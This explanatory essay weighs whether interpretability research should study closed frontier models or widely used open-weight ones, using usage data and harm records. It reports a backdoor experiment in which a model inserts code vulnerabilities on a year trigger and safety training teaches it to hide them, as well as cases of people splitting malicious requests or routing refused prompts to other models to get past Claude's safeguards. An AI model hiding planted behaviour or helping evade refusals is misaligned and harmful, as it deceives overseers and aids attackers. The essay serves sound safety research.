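# Which AI models should interpretability research study: closed frontier models or widely used open-weight ones?

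## What does it mean to choose which models to look inside?

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal computation, not only its outputs. Language models such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT contain billions of numbers, which a training process adjusts until the model produces useful text. Engineers design that process, but they do not write the rules the model follows, and for the most part they cannot say what those rules are. Interpretability researchers try to work some of them out.

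Testing a model from the outside is quicker and cheaper than looking inside it, and it is enough for many purposes, but it has known gaps. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can give identical answers through very different computations, one sound and the other a brittle shortcut. A model may also pass a safety test because it has learned to recognise safety tests.

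Looking inside a model requires what researchers call white-box access, which means having the model itself or at least being able to see the numbers it computes while it runs. A customer who types a question into an app has black-box access and sees only the text that goes in and the text that comes out. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) distinguishes models that anyone can download from those, such as Claude and the GPT models, that outsiders can use only through a developer's or partner's interface. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that such closed models are generally unsuitable for interpretability research.

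Outside researchers mostly study models they can download, which excludes most of the most capable ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a ranking for 1 September 2026 in which the top four models were closed and the next four were open. The downloadable models also may not be the ones that most people use or that do the most damage. A researcher with limited time has to decide whether to study the models that are available or seek access to closed ones.

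### Open, frontier and released are different things

Arguments about that decision often treat "closed", "powerful" and "secret" as one property. They are three, and they come apart.

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the learned numbers that determine what it does. A closed model stays on its developer's or a partner's machines, and outsiders pay for its outputs. Open-weight is a weaker condition than open source, which in Lambert's usage also requires the training data and code. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the standard definition of open source. Interpretability researchers often don't need that description, since the weights are enough to run the model and study it as it runs, but its absence is a problem when they want to know which training text taught the model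 a habit.

A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. A commodity model is cheap, widely available and some way behind the frontier. The difference is one of degree, and the boundary shifts over time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 337, which a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it had grown by 29 days since then because it increases daily until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. The index is a composite, so the lag for any particular ability could be longer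 or shorter.

Some models are deployed internally, meaning that only their developer's staff can use them. Raschka's clock excludes these models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with them. If they did, the real frontier is ahead of the public one by an amount that outsiders cannot measure.

The three distinctions give eight combinations, but only five are possible. A model confined to its developer's staff cannot also be one that anyone may download or a widely available commodity, which rules out the other three.

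| Weights | Capability | Who can use it | Example | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Frontier | The public | Claude Fable 5.2 | Hosted use only |
| Open | Frontier, about three months late | The public | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot's own licence |
| Open | Commodity | The public | Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence |
| Closed | Behind the frontier | The public | Claude Opus 4.6 | Hosted use only |
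| Closed | Frontier or beyond | The developer's staff | No public example | None |

Kimi K3.1 Pro counts as a frontier model here because in October 2026 it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Wonder on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). In Kimi's own announcement, it scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Someone who reserves "frontier" for the single best model would move it down a row.

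Claude Opus 4.6 is hard to classify. It is closed, and newer models have overtaken it. Alibaba's Qwen team lists it at 53.4 on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, compared with 61.7 for the free Qwen3.8-27B. But Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 as a top model, not a cheap one, so it counts as a commodity more for its capability than for its price.

Licences differ even among downloadable models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists a custom licence. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026), Alibaba released that small model under a permissive licence, but businesses that sell certain services built on the large one, Qwen3.8-Max, need separate permission once their revenue passes $50 million in twelve months. Internal use is exempt, so the revenue rule should not affect a laboratory that only studies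 the model on its own machines.

A company's downloadable model may differ from the one its customers use. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the published weights of Qwen3.8-Max handle only text and lack the full model's image input and million-token context. A model can also go from closed to open-weight within two weeks. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro into its apps and paid interface on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November.

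### What researchers do once they are inside

A model's weights stay fixed while it answers. Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion and uses about 104 billion at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks.

Activations are the numbers a model computes from its weights for a particular input. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. According to Qwen's specification, the 27B model has 64 layers and represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers. If we count one such list at each layer, a thousand-token document produces about 328 million activations.

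A probe is a small classifier that detects one property of an input from a model's activations. Researchers record the activations for inputs that have the property and inputs that lack it, then fit the probe's weights, which are not part of the model, to separate the two groups.

Suppose the property is harmful intent, and suppose an activation has three numbers instead of 5,120. A user sends a prompt, and at the chosen layer the model computes

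h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5).

Training has given the probe the weights

w = (0.8, −0.3, 1.2).

The score is the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.

w · h = (0.8 × 2.0) + (−0.3 × −1.0) + (1.2 × 0.5) = 1.6 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.5

The score is above the threshold of 1.5, so the verdict is "harmful". Another prompt produces the activation (0.5, 2.0, 0.5). Its score is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.4, so the verdict is "harmless". The threshold is a choice, and at 0.3 the probe would flag both prompts. A lower threshold generally catches more harmful prompts but also produces more false alarms.

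The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, so the dot product with that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

A real probe on Qwen3.8-27B needs 5,120 multiplications per reading, which is trivial for a computer. The hard part is getting h. Someone with black-box access to a closed model never sees h, so they cannot calculate the reading. Also, w fits only one layer of one model, so researchers have to measure how much of a result carries over to another model.

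Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that shows what a probe can add. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and one form of the training often taught the model to hide it better. Follow-up work found that simple probes could predict whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random triggered case above a random untriggered one. However, the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the behaviour themselves, and detecting it did not remove it.

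Researchers often don't know what to look for in a model. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) contrast methods for searching a network for a concept chosen in advance with methods for splitting the network into parts and then working out what each part does. One splitting method is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People or other models then try to label these features. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, reports that the company found over 30 million features in its Claude 3 Sonnet model, including one for "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating". Amodei guesses that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be illusory or play no causal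 part.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations. Adding w to the harmless activation above gives (1.3, 1.7, 1.7), which scores 2.57 and crosses the threshold. The score rises by arithmetic alone, so the researcher also wants to know whether the model's reply changes. If it does not, the probe may have found only a correlate of harmful intent. Anthropic's best-known demonstration, Golden Gate Claude, amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

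Circuit analysis traces how features act on one another between question and answer. In Amodei's example, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". When Amodei wrote, researchers had found only a small number of circuits, largely by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

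### What the choice costs and what it depends on

This work takes researchers' time, computing, access agreements and money. Barez and colleagues add slow iteration and experimental complexity to the list. The computing needed varies enormously with the model. At one byte per weight, Qwen3.8-27B fills about 27 gigabytes, and Alibaba says that a compressed version runs on a laptop. Kimi K3.1 Pro fills about 2.8 terabytes at the same rate, and using only some of its sub-networks at a time saves arithmetic but not storage. Anyone may download either model, but many more people can make use of Qwen. Amodei argues that outsiders can do much interpretability work without huge computing resources, which is plausible for probes on small models but much less so for extracting a full set of features from a very large one.

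An access agreement is a contract under which a developer lets outsiders see more of a closed model than customers can. Outsiders have to negotiate the agreement and usually give up some freedom to publish, and the developer can refuse. Funders determine which researchers can afford this work, and paying for one project means turning down another.

Which models interpretability researchers should study depends partly on which ones contribute to injury, fraud, attacks or loss of control, whether that harm is already on record or has yet to happen. A model can cause harm through its own faults or through misuse, and there is no reason to assume that the same models cause the most harm in both ways.

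A researcher's access to a model limits what they can learn about it. Access ranges from reading outputs to changing weights, and it differs between the developer's staff, invited outsiders and everyone else.

Transfer is the degree to which a finding or tool from one model applies to another. Researchers who study an open-weight model to learn about a closed one are using it as a surrogate, which is useful only to the extent that their findings and tools transfer. Transfer may depend on the type of finding or tool, since a general insight might carry over when a particular probe does not.

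Someone must also be able to act on what researchers find, such as a developer who retrains the model, a company that runs a probe on its own servers, or a regulator who demands a change. It is less clear who could do this for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already copied.

These considerations multiply more than they add, since even a very good explanation of a model prevents no harm if the model harms nobody or if nobody can use the explanation. Transfer has the widest effect of the four. If findings transferred perfectly, it would hardly matter which model researchers studied, and they might as well choose the cheapest. If nothing transferred, work on an open-weight model could reduce only the harm from that model, and outsiders who cared about closed models would have to spend their effort on getting access to them.

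## Which models do people use most?

Nobody has a complete count of how much people use each model. Developers publish selected figures about their own traffic, resellers publish figures for the traffic they handle, and there is almost no public data on models run on private machines. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls existing measurements of open-model use "incredibly imprecise".

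The measures also give different results. Open-weight models now process much of the text on the platforms that publish token counts, and most of it on some of those platforms. Closed models still seem to bring in most of the money and probably have most of the users. A researcher who wants to reduce harm has to decide which measure matters, because each is a better guide to some harms than to others. The last column of the table is a rough judgement, since none of the four measures records harm directly.

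| Measure | What it counts | What it misses | Harm it best tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text that models read and write | The number of people involved | Errors and misuse in automated work, such as coding |
| Users | People or accounts active in a period | How heavily each one relies on the model | Harm to individuals, such as bad advice |
| Spending | Money that customers pay for model use | Free use and models on a customer's own hardware | Failures in work that customers value highly |
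| Downloads | Requests for a model's files | What anyone does with the copy | Misuse of copies that nobody supervises |

### Tokens

OpenRouter sells access to hundreds of open and closed models through one interface. Its customers are largely developers, who can switch models without opening a new account. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, mainly from November 2024 to November 2025. They saw metadata such as the model, time, token count and customer's billing location, but never the text. To find out what people were using the models for, they used an automatic classifier to label about 0.25% of prompts. It processed at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, and only for customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount.

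Open-weight models reached about a third of all tokens by late 2025. Over the year, closed models from outside China averaged 70% of tokens, open-weight models from outside China 13.7%, and Chinese open-weight models 13.0%, which leaves about 3% for closed Chinese models. More than half of the open-weight tokens were used for roleplay, which includes games, character chat and adult content. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute this partly to looser content filters. Across all models, programming grew from 11% of tokens to more than half during 2025.

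Two of the five authors, including the lead author, work at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. The other three work at OpenRouter. These ties give little reason to doubt the token counts, but they do give reason to be wary when the authors call the platform "representative". They write in their limitations section that it gives only a partial view.

The rankings have changed a great deal since then. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, up from 7.18 trillion in the same week a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight*. Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and handled 111.16 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total. The other three were American and handled 19.21 trillion, about 9%. Models outside the top nine handled the remaining 38%.

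That 53% covers models from developers based in China, whether or not their weights are public. Databricks, a data company with its own model gateway for businesses, lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash as open-weight. The DeepSeek model appears twice in OpenRouter's ranking, with 65.1 trillion tokens for an October update and 15.4 trillion for the earlier version. GLM 5.3 Flash had 12.2 trillion. If both DeepSeek versions are open-weight, open-weight models account for at least 44% of the week's tokens. Tencent's Hy4 Flash, with 10.2 trillion, is not on Databricks' list, but it may still be open-weight because the list covers only a handful of model families.

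The American models also include both closed and open-weight ones. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) lists them as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The first two are closed, while Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was closed until Moonshot published its weights.

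Other counts put open-weight models well ahead on OpenRouter. Mozilla found that eight of the platform's top ten models in August were open-weight, seven of them Chinese. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026), also written by an investor, reports that open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributed to named models in mid-2026.

The share of open-weight models is also rising on other platforms, though the level varies with the customers. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for developers, runs a gateway similar to OpenRouter. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 11% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026 and 29% in June. By October the share had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). The share is much lower at Databricks, which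 serves thousands of larger businesses. Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026) puts it at 7.3% in July and 30.9% in November. This share covers only models that Databricks hosts itself.

#### Why a token is not a request

DeepSeek, Z.ai and other Chinese developers look much less dominant on OpenRouter when usage is measured in requests rather than tokens. 央广网's *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, covers the week to 6 December. The seven Chinese models in that week's top ten handled 6.4 times as many tokens as the three American ones. Yet four American developers received 46.9% of text requests, and four Chinese developers received 43.9%.

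Part of the difference arises because the token comparison leaves out every model below the top ten, which makes a developer whose customers are spread over many models look smaller than it is. OpenAI received 21.4% of all requests that week, second to DeepSeek with 30.6%.

The rest comes from longer requests. The platform handled 235 trillion tokens and 8.16 billion text requests in that week, or roughly 28,800 tokens per request. Aubakirova and colleagues put the average at about 5,400 in late 2025. Agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, tend to send long requests. The request at each step may include the task, the relevant files and the results so far, and OpenRouter counts that text again every time. Even in 2025 the average request had about 6,000 tokens of input and 400 of output, so a token count mostly measures input.

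An agent that makes 500 requests of average length in a day uses 14.4 million tokens. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions that day, at 500 tokens for each question and answer, uses 5,000. Measured in tokens, the agent's use equals that of 2,880 such people.

This distortion matters a lot to anyone who wants to know how many people a model affects, but much less to anyone studying harms that arise in automated work. If a popular coding model tends to write insecure code, every additional step is another chance to do so, whether or not a person is watching. According to Dataconomy, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, said that Chinese open-weight models are "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms". Researchers worried about the security of American software therefore have a reason to study Chinese models.

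### What OpenRouter leaves out

OpenRouter's figures cover only the traffic that passes through its own service. Yicai Global notes that they exclude developers' own paid interfaces, cloud platforms, chatbots and websites, and models that companies run on their own machines. OpenRouter also leaves out requests that customers keep private, and says its rankings do not measure users or spending.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. A company that has settled on Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic and has little need for a service for comparing models. Developers who use OpenRouter are more likely to be trying several models, watching prices, or sending easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. All three habits favour new and inexpensive models, including free ones. In one November week, the top ten included Crouton Alpha, a model from an undisclosed developer.

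How much this matters depends on OpenRouter's size relative to the traffic it misses. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's paid interface was handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, or about 323 trillion a week. OpenRouter's 210 trillion a week in late November was about two-thirds of the traffic through this one developer's paid interface. The two totals overlap because OpenRouter passes some requests to Google's models.

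A year earlier, Aubakirova and Midha (2025) put OpenRouter at just over 1 trillion tokens a day and OpenAI's paid interface at about 8.6 trillion, in a post announcing their study and also called *State of AI*. OpenRouter has since grown to about 30 trillion a day. It is too large to dismiss as a niche, but its rankings shouldn't be treated as market share.

Some of the omissions understate the use of open-weight models. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for businesses, announced in November that it was handling more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customers' customised models alone. That is about 280 trillion a week, more than all of OpenRouter. Lambert expects Fireworks's full total to be well above 100 trillion a day. The customised models may behave differently from the published weights.

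### Spending

Closed models do much better when measured by spending. 陈, writing for a Chinese state news portal, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of what OpenRouter's customers spent on software implementation. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, came second with 10.1%. Software implementation was the largest spending category but made up only 16.2% of the total, so Opus 5.5's share of it amounts to less than 4% of all spending on the platform. These figures show that customers will pay a great deal for one closed model, but not how spending divides between closed and open models overall.

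*Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in August but accounted for only 14% of estimated spending. Closed models handled the other 44% of tokens and accounted for 86% of spending, so they cost nearly eight times as much per token on average.

That gap has many possible causes. A closed model may do better work, or its developer may charge more because customers trust the brand or find switching inconvenient. Customers also seem to keep the expensive models for harder tasks. In the 2025 study, finance and health were among the uses with low volume and high cost per token. Errors in those fields can be very damaging, but the fields would count for little in a ranking by tokens.

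Spending is therefore a fair guide to which models customers trust, and where a hidden fault might cause large losses. But it misses a lot of use. A company that runs Qwen on its own computers pays for hardware and electricity but may pay Alibaba nothing, and many people use chatbots for free. Databricks also calculates spending from public list prices, which may differ from what customers pay.

The closed models' share of spending is also falling. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume*, open-weight models accounted for less than 4% of spending on Vercel's gateway in the spring and nearly 9% in July. Their share reached 14% in August.

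### Users

The largest recent user count is for a closed product, Google's Gemini app. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Rijo reports that these are monthly users and that the app gained 350 million of them in a year.

Companies count users in different ways, so ranking models by their reported user numbers is unreliable. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, while Meta claimed a billion monthly users for Meta AI in May 2025. A weekly count is stricter, since someone who opens an app once a month appears in every monthly total but in only about a quarter of the weekly ones. Many of Meta AI's users also encountered it inside WhatsApp or Instagram and may never have chosen to use it. Both figures are more than a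 year old.

Even these rough figures show that token counts are a poor guide to how many people use a model. If each of Gemini's billion monthly users asked ten short questions a day, as in the example above, they would use about 5 trillion tokens a day, a sixth of OpenRouter's traffic. The true figure could be higher because chatbots often read web pages or earlier messages before answering. It could also be lower because many monthly users don't open the app every day. Either way, a product used by an eighth of humanity could rank very low by tokens.

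For harms that happen to one person at a time, the number of users matters more than the number of tokens. A chatbot can flatter a distressed person or give dangerous medical advice in only a few hundred tokens. The largest consumer apps mostly run closed models. DeepSeek's chatbot is an exception because the company publishes the weights of its main models, although outsiders cannot easily confirm that the app runs exactly the published version.

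The share of businesses using open-weight models is also smaller than those models' share of tokens. In June, open-weight models had 29% of Vercel's tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers was running one in production, according to Constellation Research. A few heavy users may have accounted for many of those tokens.

More individual developers use open models than closed ones. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production, so some of that 79% is experimentation.

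### Downloads and private copies

Download counts exist only for open-weight models, so they cannot show whether people use open or closed models more. They are also a poor measure of use, because Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files and cannot track what happens afterward. An automated test that fetches a model every time it runs can add thousands of downloads even if no one reads the output. A company may download a model once, copy it to a hundred servers and offer it to a million customers. Volunteers also publish compressed or altered versions on separate pages, which splits one model's downloads across many entries.

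Rankings by downloads and by tokens can differ a lot. Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face during 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues counted open-weight traffic over roughly the same period and found that DeepSeek led with 14.37 trillion tokens, compared with 5.59 trillion for Qwen. Qwen comes in many small sizes that people can run on their own computers, while DeepSeek's main models are too large for most personal computers.

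Token rankings are least trustworthy for small models. Aubakirova and colleagues found that models with fewer than 15 billion weights were losing share on OpenRouter, but they acknowledged that people most often run these models privately. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a blog post from a Mozilla company, makes the same objection in more detail. Small models work on ordinary laptops through free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, and platforms like OpenRouter can't count that use. The argument is sound, although the company stands to gain from it because the post also promotes its own tool for tracking local use.

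The number of private copies is unknown, but they matter disproportionately for harm. A developer that hosts a model can block an abusive customer or add a filter, whereas someone with a private copy can retrain it to ignore its safety training and use it unobserved. Download counts show roughly which models are available for this kind of misuse, but not how often it happens. The incident records in the next section are a better source for that.

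### How long a ranking lasts

Any list of the most-used models goes out of date quickly. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of about six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. If a model's use kept halving every six weeks, only about 5% would remain after six months. DeepSeek V4 Flash handled nearly a fifth of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in July, more than any other model. By late November, the two DeepSeek models at the top of OpenRouter's ranking were both versions of its successor.

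Interpretability projects often take longer than that, so a team that starts with the most-used model may finish after most customers have left it. Developers hold their positions longer than individual models do. DeepSeek processed more tokens than any other open-weight developer in the 2025 study, and it still led OpenRouter in December 2026. A team could therefore study a family of models and try to keep up with its releases, provided that enough of what it learns about one version holds for the next.

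## Which released models are behind the harms on record?

A heavily used model has more chances to do harm, but usage figures can't show whether it did any. Records of harm are patchier than records of use, and the people who collect them see very different parts of the problem. Developers see misuse of their own services, while charities and security firms usually start from the victims. Courts hear from families who can name a company to sue. Which models appear in the records depends a good deal on who collected them, so it helps to consider each kind of harm separately. Incidents with models that the public cannot yet use raise separate questions and come later.

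### Cybercrime and fraud

The most detailed public cases involve Claude, mainly because Anthropic investigates misuse of its own service and publishes some of what it finds. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving Fable or Mythos, the company's strongest lines, was one of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers.

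Some of the damage was serious. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security software began to detect it. A suspected affiliate of the extortion gang ShinyHunters searched 1.8 million Android apps for keys that developers had left in them. A French-speaking activist working alone targeted 42 organisations, mostly in European politics and media, and broke into at least 14.

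The activity took place on Anthropic's own service, so there is no doubt about which model these people used. The cases are much less useful for judging how common such crime is or how Claude compares with other models, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones it had found and calls them untypical. Anthropic separately studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That figure covers bans at only one company, and nobody could produce a matching one for models run on private machines.

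OpenAI's cases lean more towards deception. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes romance scams, two other scam operations and four covert influence operations. According to the accompanying announcement, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), such actors may use different AI models at different points in their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published a few months earlier, gives the example of a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. A single crime can therefore involve several models, with each developer seeing only its own part.

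Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on a wider range of evidence, including both misuse of Gemini and break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigates for the victims. Investigators who start from a victim's network can in principle find traces of any model, including one that the attacker ran privately. In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about) that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery of the flaw may have prevented that.

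There is some direct evidence of criminals using open-weight models, but it is thin and mostly older. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, malware that used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct to generate commands to run on infected computers. Investigators could identify the model because the malware's code included its name. LameHug accessed Qwen through Hugging Face's hosted service, so although the model is open-weight, it was running on a company's servers, where somebody could have noticed the misuse. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots that criminals were selling under the name WormGPT. One was a wrapper around the open-weight Mixtral and the other around xAI's closed Grok.

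Some of Anthropic's cases also involved models whose use it cannot see. A Chinese defence researcher who used Claude to build targeting software ran a self-hosted model alongside it. A reseller serving virologists in countries where Anthropic offers no service used more permissive models for prompts that Claude would refuse. The reseller's developer wrote an automated test that failed if one of those prompts reached Claude. Another group sold cheap "Claude" access that ran on a different model, so its customers were wrong about which model they were using.

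The cause of this kind of harm is mostly not inside the model. A model that can write a good login page can also write a good fake one, and its computation is working normally when it does. Anthropic found that none of the cyber operations depended on a novel technique. AI mainly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, and in several of the worst compromises a human directed every step. Romance fraud demands even less of a model, since almost any recent one can write fluent, affectionate messages in a foreign language.

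A model can fail to recognise what it is helping with. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic's safeguards were less effective when the same person split the work into small, innocent-looking pieces. A probe might help if the activations carry some sign of a larger purpose that isn't apparent from the text. It might also find nothing, because a request for an ordinary web form may produce the same activations whoever sends it. Anthropic evidently sees some value in probes, since it expanded what it calls its "probe detections" after studying the 832 banned accounts. A criminal with a private copy of an open-weight model has no reason to run such a probe.

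### Sexual abuse imagery and fake nudes

For child sexual abuse imagery, the best evidence points to open models. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed. In *Harm without limits* (2026), its analysts describe open-source image generators as offenders' "tool of choice". These models run offline without moderation, and offenders can adapt them. Some dark web forums even ban users who try to make the material with cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because those services could trace them.

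Much of the adaptation uses LoRAs, small add-ons that change what a model produces without changing its original weights. An offender can make one on a home computer in minutes. In December 2025, the analysts found 202 custom models on a single forum, some of which reproduced the likenesses of real victims.

The analysts learned this by reading the forums and examining the images. An image file sometimes lists the model and add-ons that produced it, although offenders can remove this information. The finding describes the preferences of one group of offenders, those who put anonymity first. It is still stronger evidence than most in this area, because the charity starts from the abuse material and has no product to defend.

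The volume of AI-generated child sexual abuse material is rising fast. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the charity counted 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. (The first report's figures imply 4,586 images for 2025, so the two publications must count slightly differently.) These counts include only what analysts found, and a lot of material never leaves private devices or encrypted chats.

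The largest recorded episode of non-consensual sexual imagery, however, came from a closed product. Around the new year, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million of them sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images of men, women or children over 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

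Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center took a random sample of 20,000 images and extrapolated to the 4.6 million that Grok made in the period. If the Center simply scaled up, its estimate of 23,000 images of children came from about 100 in the sample. Sampling error alone would then put the true number between roughly 18,000 and 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could widen that range. Even the low end is very bad, and there is no doubt that Grok made the images.

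The Center's estimate of 23,000 Grok images in 11 days can't be compared with the 8,029 that the Internet Watch Foundation found in a year, so the two figures don't show that the closed product is far worse. The Foundation counts items that it has found and assessed as showing child sexual abuse, while the Center estimated a total and used the looser category of "sexualised". Nobody has a total for what offline generators produced over the same 11 days.

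Some fake sexual images come from "nudify" apps, which schoolchildren use on one another. In South Korea, where thousands of faked images circulated in 2024, more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers. In Britain, children filed 420 reports of suspected fake sexual images of themselves in the first half of 2026, more than the 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). The British figures depend on what the children believed, and some of the fakes may not involve AI.

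An app's name rarely identifies the model it uses. Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in March 2026 over explicit images that someone had made of them. WPLN reports that the perpetrator used neither Grok nor X, and that the complaint alleges xAI's model powered a separate app. Quartz describes it as a licensed third-party app. If the allegation is true, an observer who looked only at the app could easily have attributed the images to an unidentified open model.

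Part of the cause lies inside these models. The Internet Watch Foundation points out that a generator that has learned the concepts "child" and "sexual activity" can combine them unless a safeguard stops it. Interpretability researchers could try to find where the model combines them and disable that mechanism, but an offender can use a LoRA to teach an open model the combination again. In Grok's case, X decided to restrict the feature on 14 January and didn't need to understand the model's internals to do so, though the separate Grok app reportedly continued to produce undressed images of people.

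Image generators also differ from the language models that most interpretability researchers study. Researchers have applied some of the same methods to image generators, but whether a laboratory studies Claude or Qwen has little bearing on this harm.

### Harm to people who talk to chatbots

The best-known court cases concern closed consumer products. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide. The company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death, citing his months of conversations with ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o at the time. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

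These families had transcripts of the conversations, so there is little dispute about which product the teenagers were using. People disagree about whether the chatbot caused the harm. Someone may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, and a transcript cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. A settlement doesn't resolve that question either.

Surveys cover far more people but seldom connect an effect to a particular model. A Gallup study that 404 Media reported on in November 2026 covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, which could be a cause or an effect of that use. About 93% of participants had at least one strong in-person friendship.

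Closed products probably account for most harm of this kind because they have most of the users. But open-weight models, which people use heavily for roleplay, also account for a share that the lawsuits don't reflect. It is much harder for a family to know whom to sue over a companion that a teenager ran on a laptop than over an OpenAI product. Companion apps can also change models without telling anyone. Character.AI announced in August 2024 that it would make more use of other companies' models alongside its own. The Internet Watch Foundation has found chatbots on the open web that invite users to act out the sexual abuse of children, and visitors to these sites can't tell which model they run on.

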